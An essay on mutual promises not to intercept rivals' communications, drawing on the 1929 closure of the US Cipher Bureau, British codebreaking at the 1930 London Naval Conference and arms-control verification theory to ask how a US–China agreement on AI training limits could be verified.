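# Promises not to read rivals' communications, from the 1929 closure of the US Cipher Bureau to the verification of AI agreements

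## What a promise not to intercept would mean in an AI agreement

Interception means obtaining the content of messages without the consent of sender or receiver, by tapping lines, hacking accounts, bugging rooms or breaking codes. Governments have long intercepted the messages of friends and rivals, and occasionally one has stopped. In the best-known case, US Secretary of State Henry Stimson closed the office that read foreign diplomatic telegrams in 1929, a decision later summed up in the famous line "Gentlemen do not read each other's mail." In their missile treaties, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that each would watch the other with "national technical means", a state's own remote collection systems, such as satellites and radar.

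An agreement on artificial intelligence would have to choose between these precedents or combine them. It would limit frontier training, the training of AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Two months later the United States and China opened a dialogue on AI, described in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They have so far not agreed to any limit on training.

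If they did, each would fear that the other was still training in secret. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. That confidence has to come from verification, the process by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), verification mechanisms typically work by detecting violations. But somebody then has to look inside data centres and companies full of commercial and military secrets, so each side would also fear what the other's checks might expose. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists access, verification and security among the concerns that could upset the US–China talks.

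A mutual promise not to read each other's internal communications seems to address the fear of exposure, but it could also make the fear of cheating worse.

### Bargaining and detection

Communications intelligence is information drawn from other people's messages. It is one part of signals intelligence, which also covers the emissions of machines such as radars. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect a loss of control over AI, lists signals intelligence beside human, open-source, geospatial, imagery, and measurement and signature intelligence. Messages can disclose intentions, which gives them an advantage over most of these sources. If a satellite photograph shows a large building with cooling equipment on the roof, an email between two of its engineers may explain what the building is for.

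Governments use such information to gain an advantage in negotiation. A delegation might have instructions to demand a high ceiling on training but to accept one ten times lower if pressed. A rival who has read those instructions need only hold out for the lower ceiling. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, describes a tension between the shared benefits of cooperation and each party's wish to do as well as it can for itself. Reading the other side's instructions helps a party get a larger share of a deal's benefits but doesn't increase the total.

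Governments also use communications intelligence to detect violations. Under an AI agreement, they could use it to learn whether an undeclared cluster of chips exists, whether a company has restarted a forbidden training run, or whether a ministry has ordered its officials to mislead inspectors. This can benefit both sides, since an honest party gains when its rival has good reason to believe it.

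Reading for advantage and reading for compliance rely on the same taps, stolen passwords and analysts, so a promise that bars the first may also remove the second. The parties could allow interception for verification only, but nobody outside the intercepting agency could see how it used a message. A single memorandum may also set out a minister's fallback position and mention the site the minister hopes to keep off the declaration. A promise that covered only the talks would be a partial solution, because most of the bargaining comes before signature and all of the cheating comes after it. However, an agency that gave up its access during the talks might not regain it by the day the limits took effect, and parties that expect to renegotiate continue to bargain to some extent after signing.

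### What the parties would be promising

Such promises come in several forms. Unilateral restraint means giving up interception without a matching commitment from others. A government can do this quickly and without anyone else's agreement, but its rivals can keep reading its communications, and a later government can resume interception. Under an unwritten mutual norm, each side refrains from intercepting the other's communications because it believes the other is doing the same, but the two may have different ideas of what counts as a breach. A written duty can define a breach by naming the protected people and systems and any exceptions, and it can also set the consequences of a violation.

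Breaches of a promise not to intercept would be hard to detect, even with the promise written into an agreement. Successful interception leaves the message in place, and the victim usually learns of it late, through a leak, a defector or a chance discovery by a security team. Such a promise is arguably harder to verify than a limit on training, because training at least requires chips, buildings and electricity.

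The scope of the promise matters as much as its form. The table gives a rough judgement of what a party would give up under each scope.

| Protected material | Examples | Value in bargaining | Value in detecting secret training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiators' messages | A capital's instructions to its delegation | High while talks last | Low, unless they mention a plan to cheat |
| Internal messages of a ministry or company | Engineers' emails, budget discussions | High: they show real needs and fallback positions | High: they may name an undeclared site or project |
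| Data sent by machines | Missile telemetry, traffic between AI chips | Modest: they show technical progress | High, if the collector can get at them and decode them |

By this reasoning, a promise that covers only negotiators' messages protects the bargaining and leaves most of the evidence of cheating within reach. Extending the promise to internal messages would give up much more of that evidence, but a worried AI company would most want this broader promise.

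An agreement needs to treat machine data separately from human communications. Telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight, has no human author, and information from it is not communications intelligence in the sense used here. The AI counterpart is the traffic inside a computing cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes network taps, devices vetted by both sides that would log a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Analysts would then compare the logs with the work the operator had declared. Because the inspected party agrees to the tap, this is consented access, as are inspections, interviews, data exchange and testing. A clause that loosely forbade "intercepting data" could ban the taps used to verify the agreement.

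### The trade-off between transparency and security

How much a party can safely give up depends on how much checking the agreement needs and how much the other side can tolerate. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), gives the standard account. Arms races cost both sides a great deal, yet agreements that would leave both better off are scarce. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its honesty can open its territory to inspectors. With enough access, the inspectors could detect cheating, so the other side would not have to rely on trust.

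They then ask what else the inspectors would see. A visit that confirms a base has no banned weapons may also show how to attack it. A workable deal therefore has to meet two conditions. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must be likely enough to reveal cheating. The security requirement is that monitoring must not give the side doing it such a large advantage that it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If the access needed for transparency violates the security requirement, no deal is possible, even between governments that both want one.

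The formal version has a state A that monitors and a state B that may arm. In each period B can pay a cost k for a chance λ of acquiring the new weapon. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. Call S the joint saving that the deal produces, G what B would gain by becoming armed, compared with being caught and punished, and δ the weight both sides put on the next period relative to this one. When A relies entirely on its own means, a deal is possible only if

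δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the most that B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. For example, with the invented values δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.2, G = 5 and S = 1, the temptation is worth 0.25, and the deal holds only if A has at least a 20 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt in any one period.

Coe and Vaynman call an agreement of this type a "closed" deal, since B lets nobody in. They list spies, overhead imagery and eavesdropping on electronic communications as A's means of monitoring B. A promise not to intercept would rule out the eavesdropping. The deal in the example collapses if this lowers A's chance of detecting a violation from 25 to 15 per cent, but survives if the chance falls only to 22 per cent.

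Where A's own means fall short, B can make up the difference by consenting to inspections, in an "open" deal. Openness has a ceiling, which Coe and Vaynman write as

1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here W is what A could expect from a conflict after seeing inside B, N is what B could expect from one once armed, and V is what B gets if the deal breaks down while it is still unarmed. The right side is the whole value of lasting peace, and the 1 on the left is the value of the current period, which is already settled. A's temptation to exploit its view of B and B's temptation to block that view and arm must not together outweigh the value of peace. If N is 8 and V is 3, which fits the earlier numbers, peace is worth 10 and the deal holds only while W stays below about 6.7.

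A promise not to intercept therefore pushes the parties towards more consented access, and nearer to that ceiling. But the model counts only the secrets exposed by inspections, and takes whatever A learns by spying as its starting point. Real interception exposes secrets too, with no agreed limit on what the interceptor may look at. If B believed the promise, it would no longer expect to lose secrets this way, and might be more willing to admit inspectors. Which effect is larger will vary from case to case.

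The historical evidence shows that governments reason in this way. Coe and Vaynman examine Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War, settings whose arms races account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Britain resisted inspection of its forces in the early 1930s partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, a weakness that was tolerable only while other countries did not know of it. The later nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of military bases, where visitors might have gathered targets for a future attack. Coe and Vaynman picked the three settings for their variety, so the cases cannot show how often the trade-off decides the outcome. Vaynman has since given more weight to politics, and argues in a 2026 book,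 outlined in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the trade-off is worse when the restricted activity is small, quick to set up or close to civilian work, and when other secrets sit in the same place. Frontier training looks like a hard case on both counts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres above roughly 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Research is even harder to detect by satellite. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. The places an inspector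 would want to visit also hold model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), unpublished algorithms and users' data.

Some researchers want to keep interception available. Scher lists signals and communications intelligence among 28 possible ways to check a ban on research. Baker and colleagues treat national intelligence work as one of six layers of verification and note that it may work without the other side's cooperation. They also call it more adversarial than the alternatives, harder for third parties to confirm, and of unclear effectiveness. But only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare list cyber or signals intelligence as a way to find hidden computing capacity.

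Monitoring by consent can replace some of the information that the parties would lose by promising not to intercept communications. Scher suggests installing monitoring software on the work devices of high-risk organisations, with inspectors overseeing it. A company could accept this and still hold its rivals to a strict promise not to intercept, although outsiders might see more of its staff's work than any hacker would. Automated analysis could limit what the inspectors read. However, the software covers only declared devices, and a secret project would use others. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), researchers from both countries and elsewhere, discuss verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They caution that these mechanisms vary in maturity.

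### What international law already protects

Parties to an AI agreement would have a precedent in the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961), which protects embassies and other diplomatic missions. Article 24 makes a mission's archives and documents inviolable at any time and wherever they may be. Article 27 requires the host state to permit and protect the mission's free communication for official purposes, including messages in code or cipher, and makes its official correspondence inviolable. Denza explains in *Inviolability of the Archives* that, under Article 24, the host's own authorities must not interfere with the archives and the host must also protect them from others.

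The Convention covers what the table above calls the negotiators' messages, at least those that pass through an embassy. It defines official correspondence as correspondence relating to the mission and its functions. That definition excludes messages between two officials inside a ministry at home and a company's internal email.

*The Legality of International Espionage* (Pereira and da Silva, 2025) finds that the law of war addresses espionage but no treaty governs it in peacetime, although the Vienna rules prohibit it against diplomats. Most international lawyers hold that international law does not regulate spying between states at all, a view that *The Liberty to Spy* (Lubin, 2020) calls the prevailing orthodoxy and sets out to replace. Others argue that many individual acts of espionage break some existing rule, whether or not the law regulates espionage itself. Two governments that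 wanted to put the internal messages of a ministry or an AI laboratory clearly off limits would have to write that duty into their own agreement.

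## The closing of the US Cipher Bureau in 1929

In 1929, Secretary of State Henry Stimson withdrew his department's money from the Cipher Bureau, although the United States had no agreement with any other government against reading each other's communications. This unilateral restraint was more limited than its fame suggests. The Bureau was already small and short of telegrams, the Army was about to reorganise it, and the US Navy went on reading Japanese diplomatic messages.

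### A codebreaking office under commercial cover

The Bureau grew out of the First World War. Herbert Yardley, a telegrapher from Indiana, joined the State Department in 1912 as a code clerk on $900 a year and taught himself codebreaking by attacking his own government's codes on the night shift. In 1917 the Army put him in charge of a new codebreaking section, MI-8, which had 151 people by the end of the war. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a detailed US government article on his career, opens with a warning that it may be only 80 per cent true.

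When Yardley returned from Europe in April 1919, the Army was dismantling MI-8. He encouraged the head of Military Intelligence to propose a permanent successor, which the State and War Departments would jointly fund. The proposal, which Yardley probably wrote, credited MI-8 with reading almost 11,000 messages in eighteen months. It also presented communications intelligence as an aid to peace, since knowing the "true sentiments and intentions of other nations" might help determine whether the country went to war. The acting secretary of state approved the plan on 17 May, and the Army's chief of staff approved it within three days.

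That summer Yardley moved the office to a four-storey brownstone in New York. He said at first that the State Department could not legally spend its share of the money inside the District of Columbia, and later that Washington was full of spies. *The Black Chamber* (2021), a short history from the US National Security Agency, lists among the reasons that several cable companies with international connections were in New York.

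The Bureau hid its ties to the government by paying its staff in cash from a secret payroll and giving them no civil service status. Yardley and a colleague also formed the Code Compiling Company, which sold code books to businesses. Customers could visit the company's office without learning of the secure rooms behind it.

During the war, censorship law had given the State Department access to everything the commercial telegraph and cable companies carried. In peacetime, the Bureau depended on an arrangement between the government and the companies, including Western Union and Postal Telegraph, to get copies of telegrams. Yardley's staff solved the messages and sent translations to Military Intelligence, which passed copies to the State Department.

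Japan soon became the main target. In July 1919 Yardley promised to solve the Japanese diplomatic code within a year or resign, although nobody in the office knew Japanese. Within five months he had identified enough of the code to be sure of his solution. He then hired a former missionary as a translator, and the Bureau produced its first translated Japanese message in February 1920. The missionary left a few months later, disillusioned with espionage.

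### The Washington Naval Conference

In November 1921 the naval powers met in Washington to limit their fleets. The United States and Britain wanted a 5:5:3 ratio for the tonnage of the largest warships, with Japan holding the smallest share. Japan asked for 5:5:3.5.

On 28 November Tokyo sent its delegation message number 700, which told the delegates to avoid a clash with Britain and especially with America, and authorised them to accept a 5:5:3 ratio if pressed. Yardley's office had a translation by 2 December. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes could then keep pressing, knowing that Japan would give way, and about a week later it did. Yardley later compared this to playing stud poker while able to see the other player's face-down card.

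By giving up the half-point, Japan accepted 60,000 tons for every 100,000 tons of American ships in these classes, instead of the 70,000 it wanted. Ferris (2015) notes in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932* that naval officers on both sides thought the difference might decide whether Japan could hold off the US Navy in a war.

Ferris nevertheless doubts that the decrypts produced the result. Britain and the United States both demanded 5:5:3 from strong bargaining positions, so Japan might have conceded it anyway. The *New York Times* had guessed Japan's limit without breaking any codes. Yardley's office also had little success with secret British messages and learned almost nothing important about Britain's position. NSA also gives the Bureau's output a mixed review. Some translations were timely and showed disagreements inside the Japanese government, while others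 arrived late and repeated what newspapers had already printed. The late ones were still of some use in confirming or refuting press reports that the American delegation could not otherwise check.

The telegram may still have helped Hughes. He might have got the same ratio without it, but holding out was less risky because he had read the other side's actual instructions. A negotiator who had read only a newspaper's guess might have stopped pressing when the other side threatened to walk out.

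The decrypts may have helped the United States to win a better ratio, but the agreement's long-run effect on naval strength depended more on what each country built afterwards. Ferris argues that Japan, the weakest of the three powers, would have fallen much further behind in an unrestricted race, and that it scrapped far fewer ships than either of the others. Britain and Japan then built up to their limits and added many cruisers, which the treaty did not restrict in number. Congress did not fund a similar build-up, and the real American position slipped almost to 4 against Britain's 5 and Japan's 3. That gave Japan close to 75 per cent of American strength, more than the 70 per cent it had asked for in 1921.

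Yardley's staff of fourteen worked nights and weekends during the conference. According to the U.S. Army, they deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages. The staff shared a Christmas bonus of $998, and Yardley, exhausted and ill with a mild case of tuberculosis, went to Arizona to recover.

### Decline

The Bureau never reached its planned size. William Friedman's *A Brief History of U.S. Cryptologic Operations 1917-1929*, written in 1942, gives its original budget and its budget ten years later. Friedman, the Army codebreaker who took over the Bureau's files, had little respect for Yardley.

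| | Plan of May 1919 | Mid-1929 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| State Department's share | $40,000 | $15,000 |
| War Department's share | $60,000 | $10,000 |
| Staff, including Yardley | 51 | 6 |
| Yardley's salary | $6,000 | $7,500 |

The largest cut came in 1920, when the War Department reduced its contribution from $60,000 to $10,000, apparently because the Bureau's work mainly interested diplomats. That left the State Department paying most of the budget and able to close the office by itself. The Bureau had a few relatively good years after the conference, but a smaller budget in 1924 forced Yardley to dismiss more than half of his staff.

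The Bureau's supply of telegrams had also shrunk well before any official raised a moral objection, because the companies grew reluctant to hand over copies. Friedman writes that by 1929 their fear had practically dried up this source. Radio interception yielded too little to replace it. Yardley later wrote that he had turned to "rather subtle methods", which presumably meant theft, bribery or break-ins, although no surviving record confirms it.

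According to Friedman, by 1929 the office only occasionally sent in translations of a few Japanese and Mexican messages. It did no research and trained nobody. Yardley drew more than 37 per cent of the payroll and spent most of his time on private business, including real estate. Friedman built his career on the organisation that replaced Yardley's, so his description of Yardley calls for some caution. The budget and staff numbers are harder to dispute. Ferris also independently finds that the Bureau gave American negotiators nothing at the next naval conference, in Geneva in 1927.

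### Who closed the Bureau, and why

Stimson became secretary of state in late March 1929. Friedman writes that officials held back the Bureau's translations for several weeks so that Stimson could settle in before he learned of an activity that many people then considered unethical. Early in May they put a few Japanese messages on his desk. He called the work highly unethical, said his department's involvement would end at once, and ordered the department to withdraw its money.

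The head of Military Intelligence persuaded him to allow time to wind up the office. Active work stopped within weeks, and at the end of June the six employees received three months' pay in advance. They had no pensions and no right to transfer to other government jobs. Smithsonian magazine's *The Spy Who Exposed the Secrets of the Black Chamber* gives the formal closing date as 31 October 1929. Yardley's 1931 book about the Bureau made the name "Black Chamber" famous.

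Friedman's account of the scene in May rests partly on what Yardley told him, and Yardley later changed his story. By the early 1930s, Yardley believed that President Herbert Hoover had given the order and that Stimson had merely carried it out. His source was a woman journalist he never named, who had supposedly heard it from Hoover at the president's weekend retreat. Yardley repeated the claim to Friedman in 1941, and Friedman thought there might be some truth in it.

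NSA's *Herbert Hoover, the Black Chamber, and Food* quotes a July 1954 letter to a military historian in which Hoover said of the closure, "I took no part in this matter," and added that running the State Department was Stimson's responsibility. But his memory of the events was unreliable. He recalled that a code clerk had leaked news of the interceptions to make himself look important, and that Stimson had to stop the work to preserve his relations with the embassies. Other accounts of the closure mention no leak in 1929, and Hoover may have confused the closure with the later scandal over Yardley's book.

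Better evidence comes from a historical note that Friedman prepared for the files of the Armed Forces Security Agency (1951), a forerunner of the NSA. Stimson had recently published his memoirs, written with McGeorge Bundy, in which he said he had closed the office himself. Friedman wrote to Bundy's brother, a wartime friend, to ask whether there was more to the story. Bundy replied that Stimson might have consulted Hoover but had acted on his own initiative. He had a stenographic record of a 1946 conversation in which Stimson described his shock at learning of the practice from Joe Cotton, his under secretary of state. Stimson and Cotton had agreed at once that it must stop.

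Friedman concluded that the letter and the memoirs settled who had given the order. They are weaker evidence of motive, because both record what Stimson said long afterwards. Bundy did not expect Stimson's diary to help, because he thought the decision came before Stimson began writing in it daily at the State Department.

Saving money seems an unlikely motive for Stimson's decision, although the NSA's history of the Bureau suggests it was probably the reason. The closure saved his department only $15,000 a year, and an official looking for savings would have had little reason to call the work unethical or to want the staff out immediately. His decision closed the Bureau because its only other funding, $10,000 from the War Department, could not have kept Yardley's office open on its existing scale.

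The Army's plans also contributed to the closure. Correspondence about moving codebreaking from Military Intelligence to the Signal Corps, the Army's communications branch, began on 18 March 1929, ten days before Stimson took office. The secretary of war approved the transfer on 4 April. Major Albright, the officer behind the proposal, wanted one organisation to handle the Army's codemaking and codebreaking and to train people for wartime, which Yardley's office was not doing. In May the Signal Corps held two weeks of training for its codebreaking officers, as NSA's *Signal Intelligence Service* (2021) recounts. Friedman taught some of the classes, and Yardley attended.

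So Yardley's office would probably have lost its independence even under a different secretary of state. The Signal Corps offered him a temporary job at a much lower salary, expecting him to refuse and leave it free to "reorganize from the very bottom, with no entanglements from the past." But the Army wanted to keep breaking codes, and its reorganisation gave Stimson no reason to withdraw his department's money. Stimson's own objection remains the most convincing explanation for the withdrawal.

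### The famous sentence and the principle behind it

Many accounts have Stimson saying "Gentlemen do not read each other's mail" as he closed the Bureau. The earliest known record of the sentence is his 1948 memoir, *On Active Service in Peace and War*, which introduces it with "as he later said" and so does not place it in 1929.

Louis Kruh, a historian of codebreaking, examined the question in the journal *Cryptologia* in 1988. According to a note on the quotation site AZ Quotes, he concluded that the words accurately represented Stimson's feelings in 1929, but treated whether Stimson said them then as a separate question. Stimson certainly used the idea later. Bundy told Friedman that the phrase about reading other people's mail was typical of Stimson, who always came back to it.

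The memoir states Stimson's principle more fully than the sentence does, and with more limits. He believed, in foreign policy as in his personal life, that "the way to make men trustworthy is to trust them." He applied this to a time when, by his account, all nations were working in good faith for a lasting peace, and to the ambassadors and ministers whom friendly nations had sent to Washington. He did not claim that codebreaking was always wrong, and he never regretted the closure.

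The principle includes a prediction that people who know they are trusted will behave better. The closure could hardly test it, because the Bureau had been secret and nobody told the governments concerned that it had closed. Japan could not have become more trustworthy in response to a closure it did not know about. When Yardley revealed the Bureau's existence in 1931, the State Department denied all knowledge of his activities.

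Announcing the decision would also have required the United States to admit that it had read its guests' telegrams at the Washington conference, and foreign governments could not have checked that it had stopped. Yardley thought American restraint was unlikely to persuade other countries to follow, and Britain's codebreakers, for example, carried on.

### The work that continued

Stimson's order affected only what his own department funded. The Navy's codebreaking unit, started in 1924 under the cover name "Research Desk", did not depend on State Department money. Safford (1952), in *A Brief History of Communications Intelligence in the United States*, describes the unit's growth as slow, steady and uninterrupted until 1940. It had seven people in 1925 and 109 in 1936. Laurance Safford was a naval officer writing about his own service, but his account is detailed and gives staff totals for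 several dates.

The Navy mainly wanted to follow foreign navies, especially the Japanese, but in 1924 it had also begun working on Japanese diplomatic codes, partly to train its staff and partly to avoid depending on the Army. After Yardley's office closed, the Navy became the government's only source of Japanese diplomatic messages, and Safford writes that it tried to translate as many as it could. This contradicts the claim in *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* that the closure left the United States unable to break foreign diplomatic codes. If Safford is right, the United States kept reading Japan's telegrams after the closure, though through a different office and probably in different numbers.

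Burglary also helped the Navy. In about 1922, American agents had opened a safe at the Japanese consulate in New York and photographed a naval code. Agents continued to obtain diplomatic ciphers and keys from the same safe until 1938 or 1939.

The Army, meanwhile, started again with Friedman. In October 1929 he went to New York and had Yardley's boxed-up files sent to Washington. The new Signal Intelligence Service at first consisted of Friedman and one or two clerks, with the War Department's $10,000 to spend. In 1930 he took on four civilian trainees. Sources differ on when the Army began solving foreign messages again. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* dates the resumption to 1932 and calls it limited and part-time, while Friedman maintained in 1951 that the Army's work had never entirely stopped.

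Stimson's disapproval still affected how the Army worked. Safford reports that the new unit got its raw material through secret "backdoor" arrangements and at first showed its results only to the Chief Signal Officer, not even to Military Intelligence. Because the unit could share little of what it read, the closure did for a time reduce what the government as a whole could learn from foreign telegrams. But the closure gave foreign governments no commitment they could rely on.

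The restriction did not last. In 1931 the Navy gave the Army all the Japanese diplomatic keys it had recovered since the Bureau closed, and the Army gradually took over that work. In 1933 the services tried to agree on how to divide targets. According to the Naval Historical Center's *Cryptologic Challenge*, Army officers reported that the State Department had completely rejected the plan for the Army to collect diplomatic messages. Stimson had left office by then, so the objection seems to have continued after his departure, though the State Department's own files contain no record of it. The services went ahead with joint studies of interception anyway, and by about 1935 the Army could intercept diplomatic traffic itself.

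### Stimson's change of position

In 1940 Stimson returned to government as secretary of war, in charge of the department that ran Friedman's unit. By that September the Army had broken "Purple", the machine cipher that protected Japan's most important diplomatic messages. In early 1942 Stimson set up a special unit under a New York lawyer, Alfred McCormack, to analyse what the codebreakers produced. He supported their work so fully that a 1946 Army history questioned whether he had really objected to codebreaking in 1929.

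Stimson and Bundy acknowledged the "curious irony" in the memoir and explained it by saying that by 1940 the world no longer allowed anyone to act on mutual trust. This fits the conditions Stimson attached to his principle, since Japan was not a friendly nation in 1940. But those conditions make the principle a poor guide for rivals. A government that gives up interception only while relations are good will resume it when they deteriorate, which is when the other side most needs the protection.

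Bundy told Friedman, in a letter now in the Armed Forces Security Agency file, that he had pressed Stimson on this more than once. He pointed out that codebreaking had proved valuable and that Stimson himself had taken a great interest in it. Stimson answered that war and peace were entirely different, and that the whole effort of 1929 had been to live by mutual trust and honour. Bundy replied that the United States had technically been at peace in 1940 and most of 1941, when it was already reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams. Stimson would not give way, but Bundy thought that by 1946 Stimson reluctantly accepted that such work had to be done even in peacetime, provided that the State Department did not do it.

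Bundy found this unpersuasive, and what happened in 1941 shows why. The Army and Navy decoded Japan's diplomatic messages on alternate days and took monthly turns delivering the results to the White House and the State Department. American diplomats were again reading the instructions sent to the ambassador they were negotiating with, although other departments now did the codebreaking. Stimson's later rule might have spared the State Department some embarrassment, but it gave the Japanese no more privacy than they had in 1921.

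## The London Naval Conference of 1930, where Britain read the delegations' telegrams

In January 1930, less than three months after the Cipher Bureau formally closed, Stimson led the US delegation to a naval conference in London. Britain had not matched his restraint and was intercepting the telegrams of every foreign delegation, including his own. He did not know how much the British could read. The United States, Britain and Japan still agreed on a treaty.

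The delegates met to extend the Washington limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Britain and the United States wanted to apply the same 5:5:3 ratio to these smaller ships. Japan wanted 70 per cent of American strength instead of 60, above all in heavy cruisers, which carried 8-inch guns. France and Italy also attended, but the other three were prepared to sign without them.

### What the British could read

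Britain's codebreaking agency, the Government Code and Cypher School (GC&CS), treated the conference as its top priority for several months because Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald did. Webster, in *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930*, counts 397 decrypted transmissions in the agency's special file on the conference. The British archives opened the file only in 1997.

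British codebreakers had almost completely broken the Japanese codes, although some messages took them weeks. They had only partial success with American ciphers, and gaps could make those decrypts hard to interpret. The French and Italians sent many of their most important messages by diplomatic bag, out of reach of anyone tapping the cables. Ferris and Webster agree about the Japanese messages, but Ferris thinks the British mastered the traffic of all four delegations, which is hard to reconcile with the gaps Webster describes.

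Britain owed much of this success to hosting the conference in London. In 1921 GC&CS could already read the main Japanese and American codes, but Tokyo sent key instructions to its delegation in Washington over cables that Britain could not tap. At the Geneva conference of 1927, as Ferris recounts, GC&CS could both intercept and read American and Japanese messages. The talks still failed, because Britain wanted equality with the United States at a tonnage that Congress would not pay for, and reading telegrams did not resolve that disagreement.

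Before the London conference, US Navy codebreakers warned their superiors that Britain probably still had a skilled codebreaking organisation, and that cables between the US delegation and Washington would leave State Department codes "hopelessly compromised." They offered a separate system for highly secret messages, but nobody took up the offer.

The British do not seem to have known that Stimson had stopped the Cipher Bureau's codebreaking. In September 1929 the Foreign Office discovered that MacDonald had been giving the Americans word-for-word copies of British diplomatic telegrams. A codebreaker can work out a code by comparing the original text of a message with its coded version. Officials thought the US embassy might be asking for the copies for this purpose, and their explanation "thoroughly scared" the prime minister. Yardley's staff had stopped active work months earlier, but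 Stimson had kept this secret, so it did nothing to reduce British suspicion.

### From 70 per cent to the March compromise

MacDonald had given away much of Britain's bargaining strength before the delegates arrived. He wanted American support for wider disarmament, so in his 1929 talks with Hoover he accepted a smaller cruiser fleet than his navy had demanded. The two countries still disagreed about heavy cruisers, of which the Americans at first claimed 21. Britain preferred 15 for the Americans but would accept 18, with 15 for itself and 12 for Japan. If the Americans insisted on more than 18, Japan would demand more than 12, Britain would need more than 15, and the conference might collapse.

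Japan's negotiators avoided stating their own terms. They waited for offers, tried to raise them, and reported each conversation to Tokyo. The British read these reports and learned which offers the Japanese civilians thought acceptable. By late February the British also knew that politicians in Tokyo had promised to back the best settlement the civilians could get, and to make the admirals accept it.

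The Japanese delegation was divided. Its civilian and naval members reported separately to Tokyo in different codes, and each side hid material from the other. Japanese naval codebreakers were also reading their own diplomats' messages. According to Ferris, for several weeks the British understood the two factions' strategies better than either faction did.

Robert Craigie, Britain's chief negotiator, made the most use of the decrypts. He devised a plan that allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers but delayed the start of construction on the last three until the end of the treaty period. He secretly suggested it to the Japanese as a fallback if their talks with the Americans deadlocked, then followed their reactions in their telegrams home. On 13 March the American senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador Tsuneo Matsudaira agreed on a compromise that included the delay.

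The table compares the compromise with Japan's demands, mainly using figures from the historian Peter Mauch's commentary, published with Webster. Percentages are of American tonnage.

| Ships | Japan's demand | Compromise of 13 March |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 70 per cent | 60 per cent on paper, but about 70 per cent while the Americans delayed three ships |
| Light cruisers and destroyers | 70 per cent | 70 per cent |
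| Submarines | 78,000 tons | 52,500 tons, the same as the United States |
| All of these together | 70 per cent | 69.75 per cent in the final treaty |

The British and Americans could say they had held Japan to 60 per cent in the ships that mattered most, and the Japanese civilians could tell Tokyo they had 70 per cent in practice until the next conference.

Craigie had to be careful because Britain had an unwritten understanding with the United States, which he called a "Gentleman's Agreement." In November 1929 he wrote that using Japan's demands to push the Americans below 18 cruisers would break it. Ferris thinks Craigie kept to the agreement, since he sincerely believed that his plan was the only way out of the deadlock. The Americans never suspected his role, and might have judged him less generously if they had. The understanding covered bargaining tactics, and the British went on reading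 American telegrams while it was in force.

### A usable telegram and a stale one

Two of the Japanese telegrams, which Webster prints in full, illustrate how much a decrypt's value depended on when the British got it and who had written the telegram.

On 14 March the Japanese delegates cabled Foreign Minister Kijuro Shidehara about the compromise. They wrote that two months of firmness had brought the Americans to recognise an overall ratio of 70 per cent in practice, with a shortfall of little more than two hundredths. They regretted the submarine figure but doubted that they could get more. They warned that Japan would suffer badly if the other powers blamed it for a breakdown, and asked for instructions. GC&CS had solved the message by 19 March, when the Japanese cabinet was still undecided. The British therefore knew that the delegates were recommending the deal to their government.

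Rear Admiral Teikichi Hori sent the other telegram from the navy ministry in Tokyo to the naval delegates on 8 February. Hori wrote that ignoring Japan's demands amounted to an insult, and accused Britain and the United States of combining to defeat Japan as they had at Washington. If they would not give way, he wrote, Japan's best plan would be to "lead affairs into a situation where there is little hope of agreement." GC&CS solved the message on 14 March, about five weeks after it was sent and the day after the compromise.

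Ferris, in another commentary published with Webster, thinks the British would have been concerned if they had read Hori's telegram in February, and might have negotiated differently. By the time they read it, the naval delegates had just learned what their civilian colleagues had agreed to and were trying to stop the agreement. This made Hori's old message look like part of a current plan to wreck the conference, perhaps with French help.

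The British may also have misjudged its author. Mauch describes Hori as a well-known supporter of naval limits, and suggests that moderates like him needed concessions from Britain and the United States to overcome the officers who insisted on 70 per cent or nothing. If so, Hori took a hard line partly to make a treaty possible, which the British could not have learned from his exact words alone.

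The decrypts also made the danger from France look greater than it was. They showed the French chargé d'affaires in Tokyo encouraging Japan to hold firm on submarines, and MacDonald wrote in his diary that the French "have been conspiring against us!" Britain and the United States asked the French and Japanese foreign ministries about it. The chargé turned out to have acted without his government's authority, and Shidehara had already rejected his ideas.

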